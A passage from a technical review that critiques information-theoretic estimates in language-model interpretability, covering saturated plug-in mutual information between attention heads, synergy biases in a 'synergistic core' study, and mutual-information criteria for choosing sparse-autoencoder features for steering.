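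Usable information showed no clear planning horizon and failed the artificial test. The researchers point out that one version, based on linear predictions with squared error, changes when the target is rescaled, so doubling every number in the target quadruples the score. Rescaling does not explain the failure in the artificial test, however, because the scale there stays fixed. With so many dimensions and only 1,024 distinct inputs, the best linear prediction should improve steadily as more pairs match. If the test used that version, the failure probably came from fitting the predictor.

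Another result depends on an algebra error. For a model trained on web text, the researchers wanted to measure how much the previous 15 positions add to the information in the final position of the prompt. They subtracted the information in the previous 15 positions from the total for all 16, which instead gives how much the final position adds to the other 15. The low value they found therefore does not support their claim that most of the information comes from the final position. Their broader finding that recent blocks of text score higher than earlier ones does not use this calculation.

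The contrast between the grammar and path-finding tasks is more credible than the exact shape of either curve, but it still depends on codes that may suit one task better than the other. A probe could test this by predicting the 64-value code of a later activation from the full prompt activations. Subtracting the probe's loss from the entropy of that code gives a lower bound on the information the prompt activations carry about it. If this bound were well above the plug-in estimate, the prompt code must have discarded information. Repeating the comparison for each later token would show whether the discarded information accounts for the shape of the curve.

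## Dependence graphs between attention heads

The planning study compressed activations into 64 or 256 codes to count how often each pair occurred. Without this compression, a plug-in estimate may depend only on the number of samples. This seems to have happened in one of two tools from 2026 that draw graphs of attention heads, in which the strength of each link is an estimate of the information two heads share. The other tool reduces each head to one number per token, which makes estimation easier, but it reports synergy, which is harder to define than mutual information.

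### Scores equal to the logarithm of the sample size

For each token, an attention head distributes its weights over the tokens it can draw on. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) ran BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 GSM8K problems and recorded the position with the largest weight for each token. This produced a sequence of position numbers for each head on each problem. Bouchaffra then used plug-in entropies to estimate the mutual information between heads in the same layer.

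In BERT's first layer, almost every pair of heads scored 6.215, with a few at 6.204. Bouchaffra attributes the small differences to sampling noise and takes the uniform scores as a sign that the heads are highly redundant.

The published numbers suggest another explanation, which the paper does not consider. The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.215, the value at which a plug-in estimate from 500 samples saturates. If no head produces the same sequence for two problems, every head has a plug-in entropy of ln 500, and so does every pair of heads, which gives

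$$\hat I = \ln 500 + \ln 500 - \ln 500 = 6.215 \text{ nats}.$$

This calculation doesn't depend on how the two heads are related. If we shuffled one head's sequences so that the paired sequences no longer came from the same problem, all 500 pairs would still be different and the estimate would still be 6.215, as it would be for two lists of 500 random serial numbers.

Repeats should be rare, because a BERT head has about 10^85 possible sequences for a 50-token problem. The value 6.204 also fits, because if four pairs of problems gave one head identical sequences, its entropy would fall by 0.011 to 6.204, and so would its estimated information with every head that had no repeats. In one passage, Bouchaffra describes the recorded value as a single position rather than a sequence, but a score of 6.215 would then require a different position for each of the 500 problems.

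If these 500 problems were the whole population, the estimate would be correct but uninformative, as true values often are for deterministic networks. With 1,000 problems and no repeats, the estimate would be 6.91 nats for the same heads.

Mölter and Goodhill (2020) proved that plug-in estimates saturate in this way for large groups of neurons in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations*. In their model, an experimenter presents several stimuli and records the responses of N neurons a fixed number of times. For any two stimuli, some neurons respond to neither and only add independent noise, and their number grows faster than ln N. The chance that any two recordings match then falls faster than any power of 1/N. Once all recordings are different, the estimate equals the entropy of the stimulus, even if the responses are independent of the stimulus.

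Repeated samples become rare with only a few dozen neurons. If 20 units are independently on or off with equal probability, 500 samples have about an 11% chance of containing a repeat. With 40 units, the chance is about one in nine million. Attention sequences are not independent noise, so the theorem does not cover them directly, but Mölter and Goodhill argue that the problem applies wherever the number of possible states is large and the estimate relies on counts. The plug-in estimate can reach its logarithmic ceiling even when there is no dependence, whereas InfoNCE, which also has a logarithmic ceiling, can reach it on new data only if its critic finds a strong dependence.

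### Triples of heads

Bouchaffra also scored groups of three heads, using

$$H_{ij}+H_{ik}+H_{jk}-H_i-H_j-H_k-H_{ijk}.$$

The triple score is an older measure, co-information, with its sign reversed. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, so a negative triple score means that redundancy outweighs synergy, though both may be present. Every triple that Bouchaffra computed was negative, including a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2's first layer. Bouchaffra presents this as evidence of redundancy among heads beyond what is found in pairs.

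Saturation would produce the same number. Suppose heads 0 and 2 never repeat a sequence, head 1 sometimes does and has a lower entropy h, and no combination of two or three heads repeats. The four joint entropies are then all ln 500, and the score is

$$3\ln 500-(2\ln 500+h)-\ln 500=-h.$$

The paper does not give head 1's entropy, but describes it as lower than the other heads'. An entropy of 5.403 would explain both the triple score and the range of pair scores in that layer, about 5.4 to 6.2, because pairs that include head 1 would score 5.4 and pairs of saturated heads would score 6.2.

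The negative sign is also unsurprising. When no combination repeats, the score is negative whenever the three entropies add up to more than 2 ln 500, or 12.4 nats, and here they would add up to 17.8. Shuffling the heads' sequences independently would almost certainly leave the score unchanged, so the negative sign is not evidence of redundancy.

### From the graph to pruning

Bouchaffra used the estimates to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. The importance score for head i is

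$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\hat I(i;j),$$

and the heads with the lowest scores in each layer go first. The formula approximates a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's total among its members according to their contributions.

If one head in a saturated layer of 12 has a lower entropy h, its information with each of the other 11 heads is h, so its score is h + 5.5h = 6.5h. Each of the other heads has information ln N with ten heads and h with the lower-entropy head, so its score is 6 ln N + 0.5h. With h = 5.403 and N = 500, the lower-entropy head scores 35.1 and each of the others scores 40.0.

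The low-entropy head therefore ranks last regardless of its relationship to the other heads. The same is true if several heads have lower entropy. As long as no pair of sequences repeats, the estimate for any pair is $H_i+H_j-\ln N$, and the importance score becomes $6H_i$ plus a constant shared by the whole layer. The method then ranks the heads by their own entropy, and the 66 pairwise estimates add nothing to the ranking. In GPT-2's first layer, the method did remove head 1 at every pruning level.

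Pruning heads by this score worked better than random pruning at higher pruning rates. Bouchaffra measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 20% of heads pruned, perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4 using the score and to about 38.0 with random pruning. At pruning rates of up to about 12%, random selections were sometimes better.

The result at 20% suggests that the score helps identify heads GPT-2 can do without. It does not validate the graph, because ranking heads by entropy alone, which would have been the natural comparison, would select the same heads in any saturated layer. The result also does not validate the game-theoretic argument for the score, which assumes that the pairwise terms measure interactions.

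Entropy may also be a poor general guide to a head's importance. A head that always attended to the previous token would produce the same sequence for any two problems of equal length. Its entropy would be low, making it an early candidate for removal even if later layers relied on it heavily. Accurate estimates of shared information would not fix this scoring method, because the score rises with shared information. A head that duplicated another would tend to score higher than a head with the same entropy that did something unique.

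### Splitting information into kinds

A mutual information score for two heads cannot show whether they carry the same information about something else or complement each other. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to separate these cases. It divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ have about a target $Y$ into four parts, often called atoms:

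$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn},\\
I(X_1;Y) &= \text{Red}+\text{Un}_1,\\
I(X_2;Y) &= \text{Red}+\text{Un}_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. In the earlier example, where the label is whether two units match, the information is purely synergistic because neither unit alone carries any information about the label.

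There are three equations and four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the atoms separately. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;X_1),\,I(Y{=}y;X_2)\},$$

where each term inside the braces is the information a source gives about one particular outcome. A simpler choice, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

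Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to two variables that change over time in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. The target is the next state of both variables. Information can be redundant between the variables, unique to either one, or synergistic, both before and after the change, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, suppose two random bits are followed by two new bits that are random except that their sum is odd if the previous sum was odd and even if it was even. Each original bit alone predicts nothing, but together they carry 1 bit about whether the next sum is odd or even. This information is synergistic both before and after, and is written Syn→Syn. Standard information theory and the two-source decomposition supply only 15 equations for the 16 atoms, so this method too needs an extra definition.

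### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this decomposition to language models, following earlier work on brain scans. They gave Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing emotional dialogue, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same for experts, alternative blocks of the network that the model switches between.

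They calculated persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) and persistent redundancy (Red→Red) for every pair of heads and averaged each over prompts. For each head, they then averaged over all pairs containing it. They ranked the heads by each measure and subtracted one rank from the other. In every model, heads in the middle layers ranked as most synergistic and heads in the early and late layers as most redundant. The researchers call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare them to brain regions associated with complex thought.

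Because the score is a difference between ranks, it averages zero across the heads of any model. A positive value means that a head ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy. Some heads would rank high even if synergy were tiny throughout the model, so a high score does not establish the paper's claim that these heads' interactions are mostly synergistic.

Reducing each head's output vector to its length also discards much of the information in it, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Two heads can pass on entirely different content while their output lengths rise and fall together, for instance because both respond strongly to punctuation.

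### Biases that do not cancel

The study does not say how it estimated information from these series. The software toolbox it cites does not settle the question, because Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid’s documentation!* describes the Python version as suitable for both continuous and discrete data. It is also unclear which redundancy function the study used. The methods section gives the formula for $I_{\min}$, but a later paper by Fernando Rosas, one of the study's researchers, says that the study used MMI.

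The choice of estimator matters because synergy is what remains after subtracting other estimates. With MMI, the equations reduce to

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y)-\max\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

Suppose each source has R possible values and the target has S. By the first-order formula for plug-in bias, the joint term is too high by about $(R^2-1)(S-1)/2N$, and a single-source term by only $(R-1)(S-1)/2N$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

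$$\frac{R(R-1)(S-1)}{2N},$$

which is R times the bias in redundancy. More bins therefore favour synergy.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same imbalance in simulations with several definitions of redundancy and in recordings from pairs of neurons in mice and a monkey. In three datasets, the uncorrected synergy estimates exceeded the corrected values by about 60%, 200% and 800%, while redundancy hardly changed. In two of the three, synergy was higher than redundancy before correction, and correction removed or reversed that difference. In another dataset, uncorrected discrete estimates showed synergistic information about an image in brain activity recorded before the image appeared, and the corrections removed it.

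The imbalance is larger in the 16-part decomposition. If the series are independent and each head has R levels, the first-order bias is $(R-1)^2/2N$ for persistent redundancy and $R^2(R-1)^2/2N$ for persistent synergy. This ignores the additional effect of taking minimums over noisy estimates. A 100-token response gives 99 transitions from one token to the next, which leads to these values in nats:

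| Levels per head | Bias in persistent redundancy | Bias in persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Averaging over 60 prompts would not remove this bias if each prompt had its own estimate. Successive tokens are not independent samples, so the effective sample size may be well below 99. Lorenz and colleagues recommend at least $4SR^2$ samples even with their corrections. When the target is the next state of both heads, this requires 64 samples for two levels, 324 for three and 1,024 for four.

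This may not have affected the synergistic core much. If the researchers assumed normally distributed data and computed information from correlations, the bias was probably small, since Lorenz and colleagues found it negligible when each source is a single number. An equal bias for all heads would also leave their ranks unchanged. With discrete data, however, the bias is larger where the true information is lower, so it could affect some layers more than others.

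### Synergy between independent heads

Even unlimited data would not remove a more basic problem. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in the technical appendix to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that MMI can report redundancy between uncorrelated sources. In the 16-part decomposition, this error can also create synergy.

Suppose two heads are independent random bits, and each keeps its value at the next step. Each head's current state carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, so MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the two bits are different. The same happens when we exchange past and future. Persistent synergy is an alternating sum of 16 such terms, and here it equals 2 bits, which is all the information the pair's current state carries about its next state.

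| Two heads | Persistent redundancy (bits) | Persistent synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, each keeps its value | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, each keeps its value | 0 | 2 |
| Only the odd or even sum persists | 0 | 1 |

The independent heads score higher than the example that Mediano and colleagues designed to be synergistic. Other atoms are negative, which balances the total. The $I_{\min}$ formula gives the same result if we assume that no information is redundant both before and after, as seems right for independent heads.

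When MMI is applied to normally distributed series, the persistent synergy of two independent heads is twice the information that the less predictable head carries about its own next value. This comes to 0.29 nats if successive values in each series have a correlation of 0.5. A head whose output length changes slowly and independently of other heads will therefore look synergistic, while heads whose output lengths rise and fall together will look redundant. The synergistic core could partly reflect where the slowly changing, independent heads are.

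The same effect could explain a difference between the two graphs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the synergy graph has short paths between heads throughout the network, whereas the redundancy graph divides into modules, and they note the same contrast in the human brain. If synergy between two heads depends mainly on how predictable each one is, the most predictable heads will all have strong links to one another, with no reason for modules to form. One could measure this effect by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt, which would keep each head's predictability and remove any interaction.

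### Other redundancy functions and noise levels

Other definitions can give different amounts of synergy. Suppose two sources are independent random bits and the target is 1 only if both are 1. Together the sources carry 0.81 bits of information about the target, and each alone carries 0.31. MMI gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a privacy-based definition, in which synergy is the most one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. This definition gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same target.

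Riedl and Rosas note that some properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose. They also describe MMI as an upper bound on redundancy. In the two-source equations, increasing redundancy raises synergy by the same amount, so MMI gives the highest synergy of any definition within this bound. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the competing measures, cites further inconsistency results from the same year.

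Even with a fixed definition, the balance can change with the amount of noise. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with a target that is half the sum of two correlated sources, plus noise. Both sources have variance 20 and their covariance is 10. Their MMI formulas give the following values in nats:

| Noise variance | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy |
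|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.018 |

The relationship between the sources and the target is the same in each row, but synergy is larger than redundancy in the first row and smaller in the others. To correct for this, Liardi and colleagues compare each atom with its values in random systems that have the same total information. Dividing each atom by the total does not help, because the atoms do not grow in proportion to it. Without an adjustment like theirs, middle-layer heads could rank as more synergistic only because their output lengths are easier to predict from one token to the next.

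### Untrained networks and ablation

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the pattern comes from training by examining published snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of its training. At the earliest stages the ranks showed no clear pattern across layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually and then stabilized.

This is good evidence that the peak isn't caused by the architecture alone, or by an estimator that would produce it from any activations. It is weaker evidence that the ranks measure interaction, because training also changes how predictable each head's output length is, so a peak could emerge even if pairs of heads varied independently.

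The researchers then removed heads from four models, from most to least synergistic, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The change was larger than when they removed heads in random order, which they did five times. In a second experiment, they added noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads (or experts, in DeepSeek). Accuracy on MATH problems fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

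They also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each way of choosing the half. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The advantage (Hedges' g) was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5.0 over the most redundant half. These estimates are very uncertain with so few runs, and an approximate 95% interval for the first runs from about 0 to 2.8. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference.

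These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter. But most of those heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the results might reflect a difference between layers rather than synergy. Comparing high- and low-ranked heads within the same layer would test this.

Other researchers have found that models can lose many middle layers with little harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks too simple to require integrating information. This is reasonable, but confirming it would not show that synergy between output lengths measures integration.

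### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic-core study as one of three main examples in a broader argument about emergence. AI researchers often call a capability emergent when they cannot trace it to individual parts of a system. Riedl and Rosas object that such claims cannot be properly compared or disputed. They propose a formal condition that counts behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. The same condition would apply to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

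Their case for precision is strong. Anyone who reports synergy has to name the parts, the target and the time scale, so others can check the claim. The condition also rules out some loose uses of the word. For example, if every agent in a group gives the same answer, their agreement is redundancy, even if the group performs well.

But the synergistic-core study does not clearly meet this condition. Its target is the next output length of the same two heads, not a task outcome such as the correct answer. The ablation experiments measure performance, but not how much information pairs of heads carry about it. A direct test would use the correctness of the answer as the target, with many problems as samples.

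Riedl and Rosas warn that errors compound because synergy is calculated as a residual of large estimates, and that pairwise analysis misses interactions among three or more heads. They ask researchers to name the estimator, compare the result with a suitable null and try a second redundancy function "from a different family, able to disagree with the first". Comparing MMI with $I_{\min}$ would be a weak check of this last kind, since both give nonzero redundancy for two independent bits when the target is the pair itself.

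## Choosing features and directions for steering

Two recent tools use mutual information to choose which of a sparse autoencoder's tens of thousands of features to use for steering. One describes each feature in words, so that a person or another model can pick the relevant ones. The other compares how often features activate in different datasets. This comparison is easy to score for one feature but harder for all of them together. With either tool, an informative feature may still be a poor choice for steering.

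### Explaining features with words

Researchers usually explain a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this favours repeated phrases over topics, since a text has one topic but many local patterns. They look instead for the set of words that shares the most information with a feature. Assuming that each feature vector $W_c$ stands for exactly one piece of knowledge, they choose the word set $V'$ that maximizes

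$$\sum_{w\in V'} p(w\mid W_c)\,\log p(W_c\mid w).$$

They don't estimate these probabilities from text. They take the dot product of the feature vector with each word's output embedding, the vector a model uses to score that word as the next token, and convert the dot products into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(w\mid W_c)=\frac{\exp\langle e_w,W_c\rangle}{\sum_{w'}\exp\langle e_{w'},W_c\rangle},\qquad p(W_c\mid w)=\frac{\exp\langle e_w,W_c\rangle}{\sum_{c'}\exp\langle e_w,W_{c'}\rangle}.$$

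The first sum runs over the vocabulary and the second over all 65,536 features. The second probability is low for words that match every feature equally well.

The score depends only on the weights, so it has no sampling error. But it does not estimate mutual information in any data. If the feature were certain, as the derivation assumes, its entropy would be zero and so would its mutual information with any words. Unlike mutual information, the score also changes if the feature vectors become longer.

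The printed formula can also rank irrelevant words above relevant ones. Every term is negative or zero, so a word scores well if its term is close to zero. Suppose a relevant word has a probability of 0.01 in both softmaxes, and an irrelevant one has a probability of one in a million in both. Their terms are −0.046 and −0.000014, so the irrelevant word ranks higher. The published word lists mostly look sensible, so the code probably ranks words differently.

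Wu and colleagues applied the method to the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. A model from the GPT-4o family summarized each explanation, then judged in a separate session whether the words or passages fitted the summary. The table shows how often they fitted.

| Explanation | Features that fired on validation texts | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating passages | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| The same passages with unimportant words masked | 38.8% | 15.1% |
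| Word lists | 67.4% | 67.0% |

The last column favours word lists because about 61% of the features never fired on the validation texts, so the other methods had no passages to show for them. The figures imply that word lists succeeded for about 67% of the features that never fired, almost the same rate as for the active ones. The test therefore measures whether a list has a recognizable theme, not whether the feature responds to that theme. Testing lists of random words would show how often the judge finds a theme by chance.

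For steering, the judge picked 141 features related to safety and 48 related to harm. Wu and colleagues then tried to protect the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. They removed the safety features' current contribution to the activation and added 2.5 times those features' average vector.

| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
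|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Erase harmful features | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Add safety features | 73.2% | 6.0 |
| Both | 72.8% | 5.9 |
| Prompt reminding the model to be responsible | 73.0% | 6.3 |

The reminder worked about as well as steering and reduced helpfulness less. When the researchers chose safety features from the two kinds of passages instead, the attack rate was 83.0% or 80.6%, so using the word lists selected better features. But steering helped at only one of the three layers they tried. At the other two, the attack rate was slightly higher than with no defence. They didn't test 141 random features, which would show how much of the effect at the successful layer depends on the explanations.

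### Scoring features by how often they fire

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Hirofumi Morise works with firing rates. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p_A$ of the samples from dataset A and $p_B$ of those from dataset B. If a text is equally likely to come from either dataset, the feature's firing carries this much information about which one it was:

$$j = h\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right)-\frac{h(p_A)+h(p_B)}{2},\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

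This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two firing patterns. At firing rates of 80% and 20%, it is 0.19 nats, the value for the film-review feature.

Morise adds up the scores of all features to measure the distance J between the model's current state and a target dataset, then looks for a steering vector that reduces J:

1. Build a candidate vector as a weighted sum of a few features' decoder vectors, which are the directions the autoencoder uses to rebuild activations.
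2. Predict how adding the vector would change each feature's firing rate. Morise passes the vector back through the encoder and treats each rate as a smooth S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the result.
3. Approximate J by a second-order expansion, so that it becomes a quadratic function of the weights.
4. Add features one at a time, choosing whichever lowers J most. Exclude any that would move the model too far from a general reference distribution.

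The optimal weights then have a closed-form solution, and the method finds them without generating text. The overall strength still requires trial and error because the slope of the S-shaped function is unknown. The approximation also treats features separately, but this autoencoder keeps only the 256 most active features for each input, so increasing one feature can remove another from that set.

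The method prefers features whose decoder vectors shift many firing rates towards the target, rather than simply picking the features with the highest scores. A feature can therefore be useful even if it fires equally often in both datasets. In a safety experiment that compared harmful and harmless responses, Morise used a simpler first-order version. Many of the features it preferred had similar firing rates in the two datasets. Six of the top ten responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which have no obvious link to safety. On 100 jailbreak prompts, steering with ten features gave the best overall safety scores of the steering methods compared.

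### Why one feature is easy and 65,536 are hard

A single on/off feature and a choice of two datasets make a table with only four cells. If the feature carries no information about the dataset, the plug-in bias is 1/(2N) nats, where N is the total number of samples. With N = 20,000, the bias is 0.000025 nats, which is negligible for almost any purpose.

Summing over 65,536 features multiplies the bias. The table shows how much useless features would add to the sum if they were independent and fired often enough for the approximation to hold.

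| Samples | Average score of a useless feature (nats) | Sum over 65,536 | Best of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 33 | 0.009 |
| 20,000 | 0.000025 | 1.6 | 0.0005 |

Even with 20,000 samples, the false total is more than twice 0.69 nats, the maximum possible for two equally likely datasets. The true sum can also exceed this limit, because it counts shared information repeatedly. Ten identical copies of the film-review feature would sum to 1.9 nats but together carry only 0.19. J therefore measures distance, not the information in the whole firing pattern. Estimating that information would require working with combinations of 65,536 features, and almost every sample would have a unique combination.

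The last column matters when someone picks the highest-scoring features, because the best of 65,536 useless features scores about 19 times their average. A feature that fires on 10% of one dataset and 5% of the other has a true score of 0.0046 nats. With 20,000 samples, it would score well above the best useless feature, but with 1,000 samples it could rank below useless features.

Morise's datasets are large enough to avoid most of this. Each of the seven question types in the main experiment has between 10,164 and 15,701 texts, so any comparison of two types uses more than 20,000. The steering vector is also less sensitive than J to sampling error. When a feature's two rates are close, its effect on the gradient of J is proportional to the difference between them. Errors in that difference can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel across features, while errors in J are positive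 on average. But the selection step squares the gradient, so noise can still make a useless feature look helpful.

A separate experiment is more vulnerable to this bias. Morise steered the model at one token, then measured J in later layers from 200 texts with four positions each. With 800 samples on one side and about 14,000 on the other, the same approximation gives a bias of 0.00016 nats per feature. The total would be about 5 nats for the 33,000 features that fired at least once during the autoencoder's training, and less if many of them rarely fire on these texts. But the bias would raise J by a similar amount at every steering strength, so Morise's main observation, that J reaches its minimum at similar strengths in several layers, should still hold.

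### Rare features and related samples

Most features in such an autoencoder fire rarely. At most 256 are active at a time, so the 33,000 live features fire, on average, in less than 0.8% of samples, or about eight in 1,000. A feature that never fires scores exactly zero, so the totals in the table are too high for a real autoencoder.

But rare firing can also produce more high-scoring useless features than the approximation predicts. Suppose 1,000 texts are split evenly between two datasets, and 33,000 useless features each fire on 14 of the texts. Each feature has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of firing on texts from only one dataset, so about four features should do so. Each of those four would score 0.0098 nats, slightly more than the best useless feature in the table.

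Related samples reduce the effective sample size. If a feature tends to stay on throughout a text, 20,000 tokens from 1,000 texts may provide only as much information as 1,000 independent samples, and the bias would then be 20 times larger than if every token were independent. Morise averages the activations of four neighbouring tokens before applying the autoencoder, so those four are not counted separately. The texts are still related, because up to 16 questions of each type concern the same topic. This overlap has less effect than it otherwise might because every question type starts from the same 1,000 topics, so differences between topics mostly cancel.

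Correlation between features doesn't change the expected sum of the false scores, but it makes an extreme false score less likely to arise by chance, because features that fire together provide fewer independent scores.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features that distinguish a model's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones. They compared average activations rather than estimating information. To account for the number of features, they randomly regrouped the responses 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. The real maximum was statistically significant by this test (p < 0.005). However, the 4,000 responses from each of their smaller models came from only 40 prompts, and shuffling individual responses treats them as independent, so chance differences could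 be larger than the test suggests. For some of their other results, they allowed for this by resampling whole prompts, which in one case widened a 95% interval from 79–93% to 77–97%.

### Results on seven types of question

In the main experiment, a language model had to write one question about a debate topic, and only the steering vector indicated what type of question to ask. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, classified the questions for 200 new topics. Morise compared the method with SDCV, which ranks features by the difference in their average activation relative to its variance, and with prompts that asked for the type directly.

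The table shows the share of questions of the intended type for Gemma-2-9B-IT, steered at layer 31. All scores come from settings that kept the average format score at or above 4.9 out of 5.

| Type of question | Morise's method | SDCV | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
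| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |

Morise's method averaged 0.95 and SDCV 0.88, but most of that gap came from questions about scope. With 200 topics, a share near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.015, so several of the other differences are too small to interpret. At layer 20, the averages were almost equal (0.87 and 0.86), and SDCV was better on scope.

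The results for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct were more mixed. Morise's method did much better than SDCV and prompting on evidence (0.85 against 0.49 and 0.55). But prompting did much better on causes (0.86 against 0.44), and SDCV did best on scope.

The comparison favours steering in some ways. Morise reports the best score over many steering strengths, apparently chosen on the same 200 topics, and the new method also had two budgets to choose from, an option SDCV lacks. The model that judged the results had also selected the texts used to build the steering vectors, with the same instructions, so the vectors may partly reflect how that model classifies each type. Using a different judge and choosing the settings on separate topics would make the test fairer. The experiment shows that the vectors change the type of question a model generates, but not that the information score is the reason, because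 the two steering methods also build their vectors differently.

### Features that recognize without steering

Suppose two features both fire on every positive film review and on no negative one. Each has the full 0.69 nats of information about the verdict. If later layers use only the first feature's decoder vector when choosing words, steering with the second will have no effect, even though the two features will have the same information score however much data is used.

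Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored each feature's input and output roles separately. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's vector most favours when passed directly to the output layer. The input score measures how well those tokens match the ones that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Wu and colleagues' word lists also come from the output layer's embeddings, so an output score would be a natural test of whether those words describe a feature's effect.

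In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 whole autoencoders, which they trained across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge describe features from examples and then predict which new passages would activate them. They scored steering by rating the model's text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

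They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selections use a feature's effect on the output, and both roughly double the steering score or more. Part of the gain in the last row may be due to chance, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best. All the scores are low, given a maximum of 2.

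They also state that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once they select effective features, but their calculation doesn't test this. They correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found −0.07. If every autoencoder gained the same percentage, interpretability would be unrelated to the gain, but its original correlation of 0.30 with the steering score would remain. Testing the claim would require correlating interpretability with the scores after selection.

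A label can also describe a feature's effect at one steering strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in statements that the model has no personal feelings. They asked the model about its identity while steering the feature at different strengths.

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
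|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Increasing the strength to +500 removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. The model instead began to write about contemplation and introspection, but much of that text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 responses avoided repeated phrases and kept a varied vocabulary. A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B provides a clearer example. At a strength of −200, the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text remained as varied as before. Such switches may be uncommon, since a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example, although most of that model's text was already repetitive at the strengths where its style changed.

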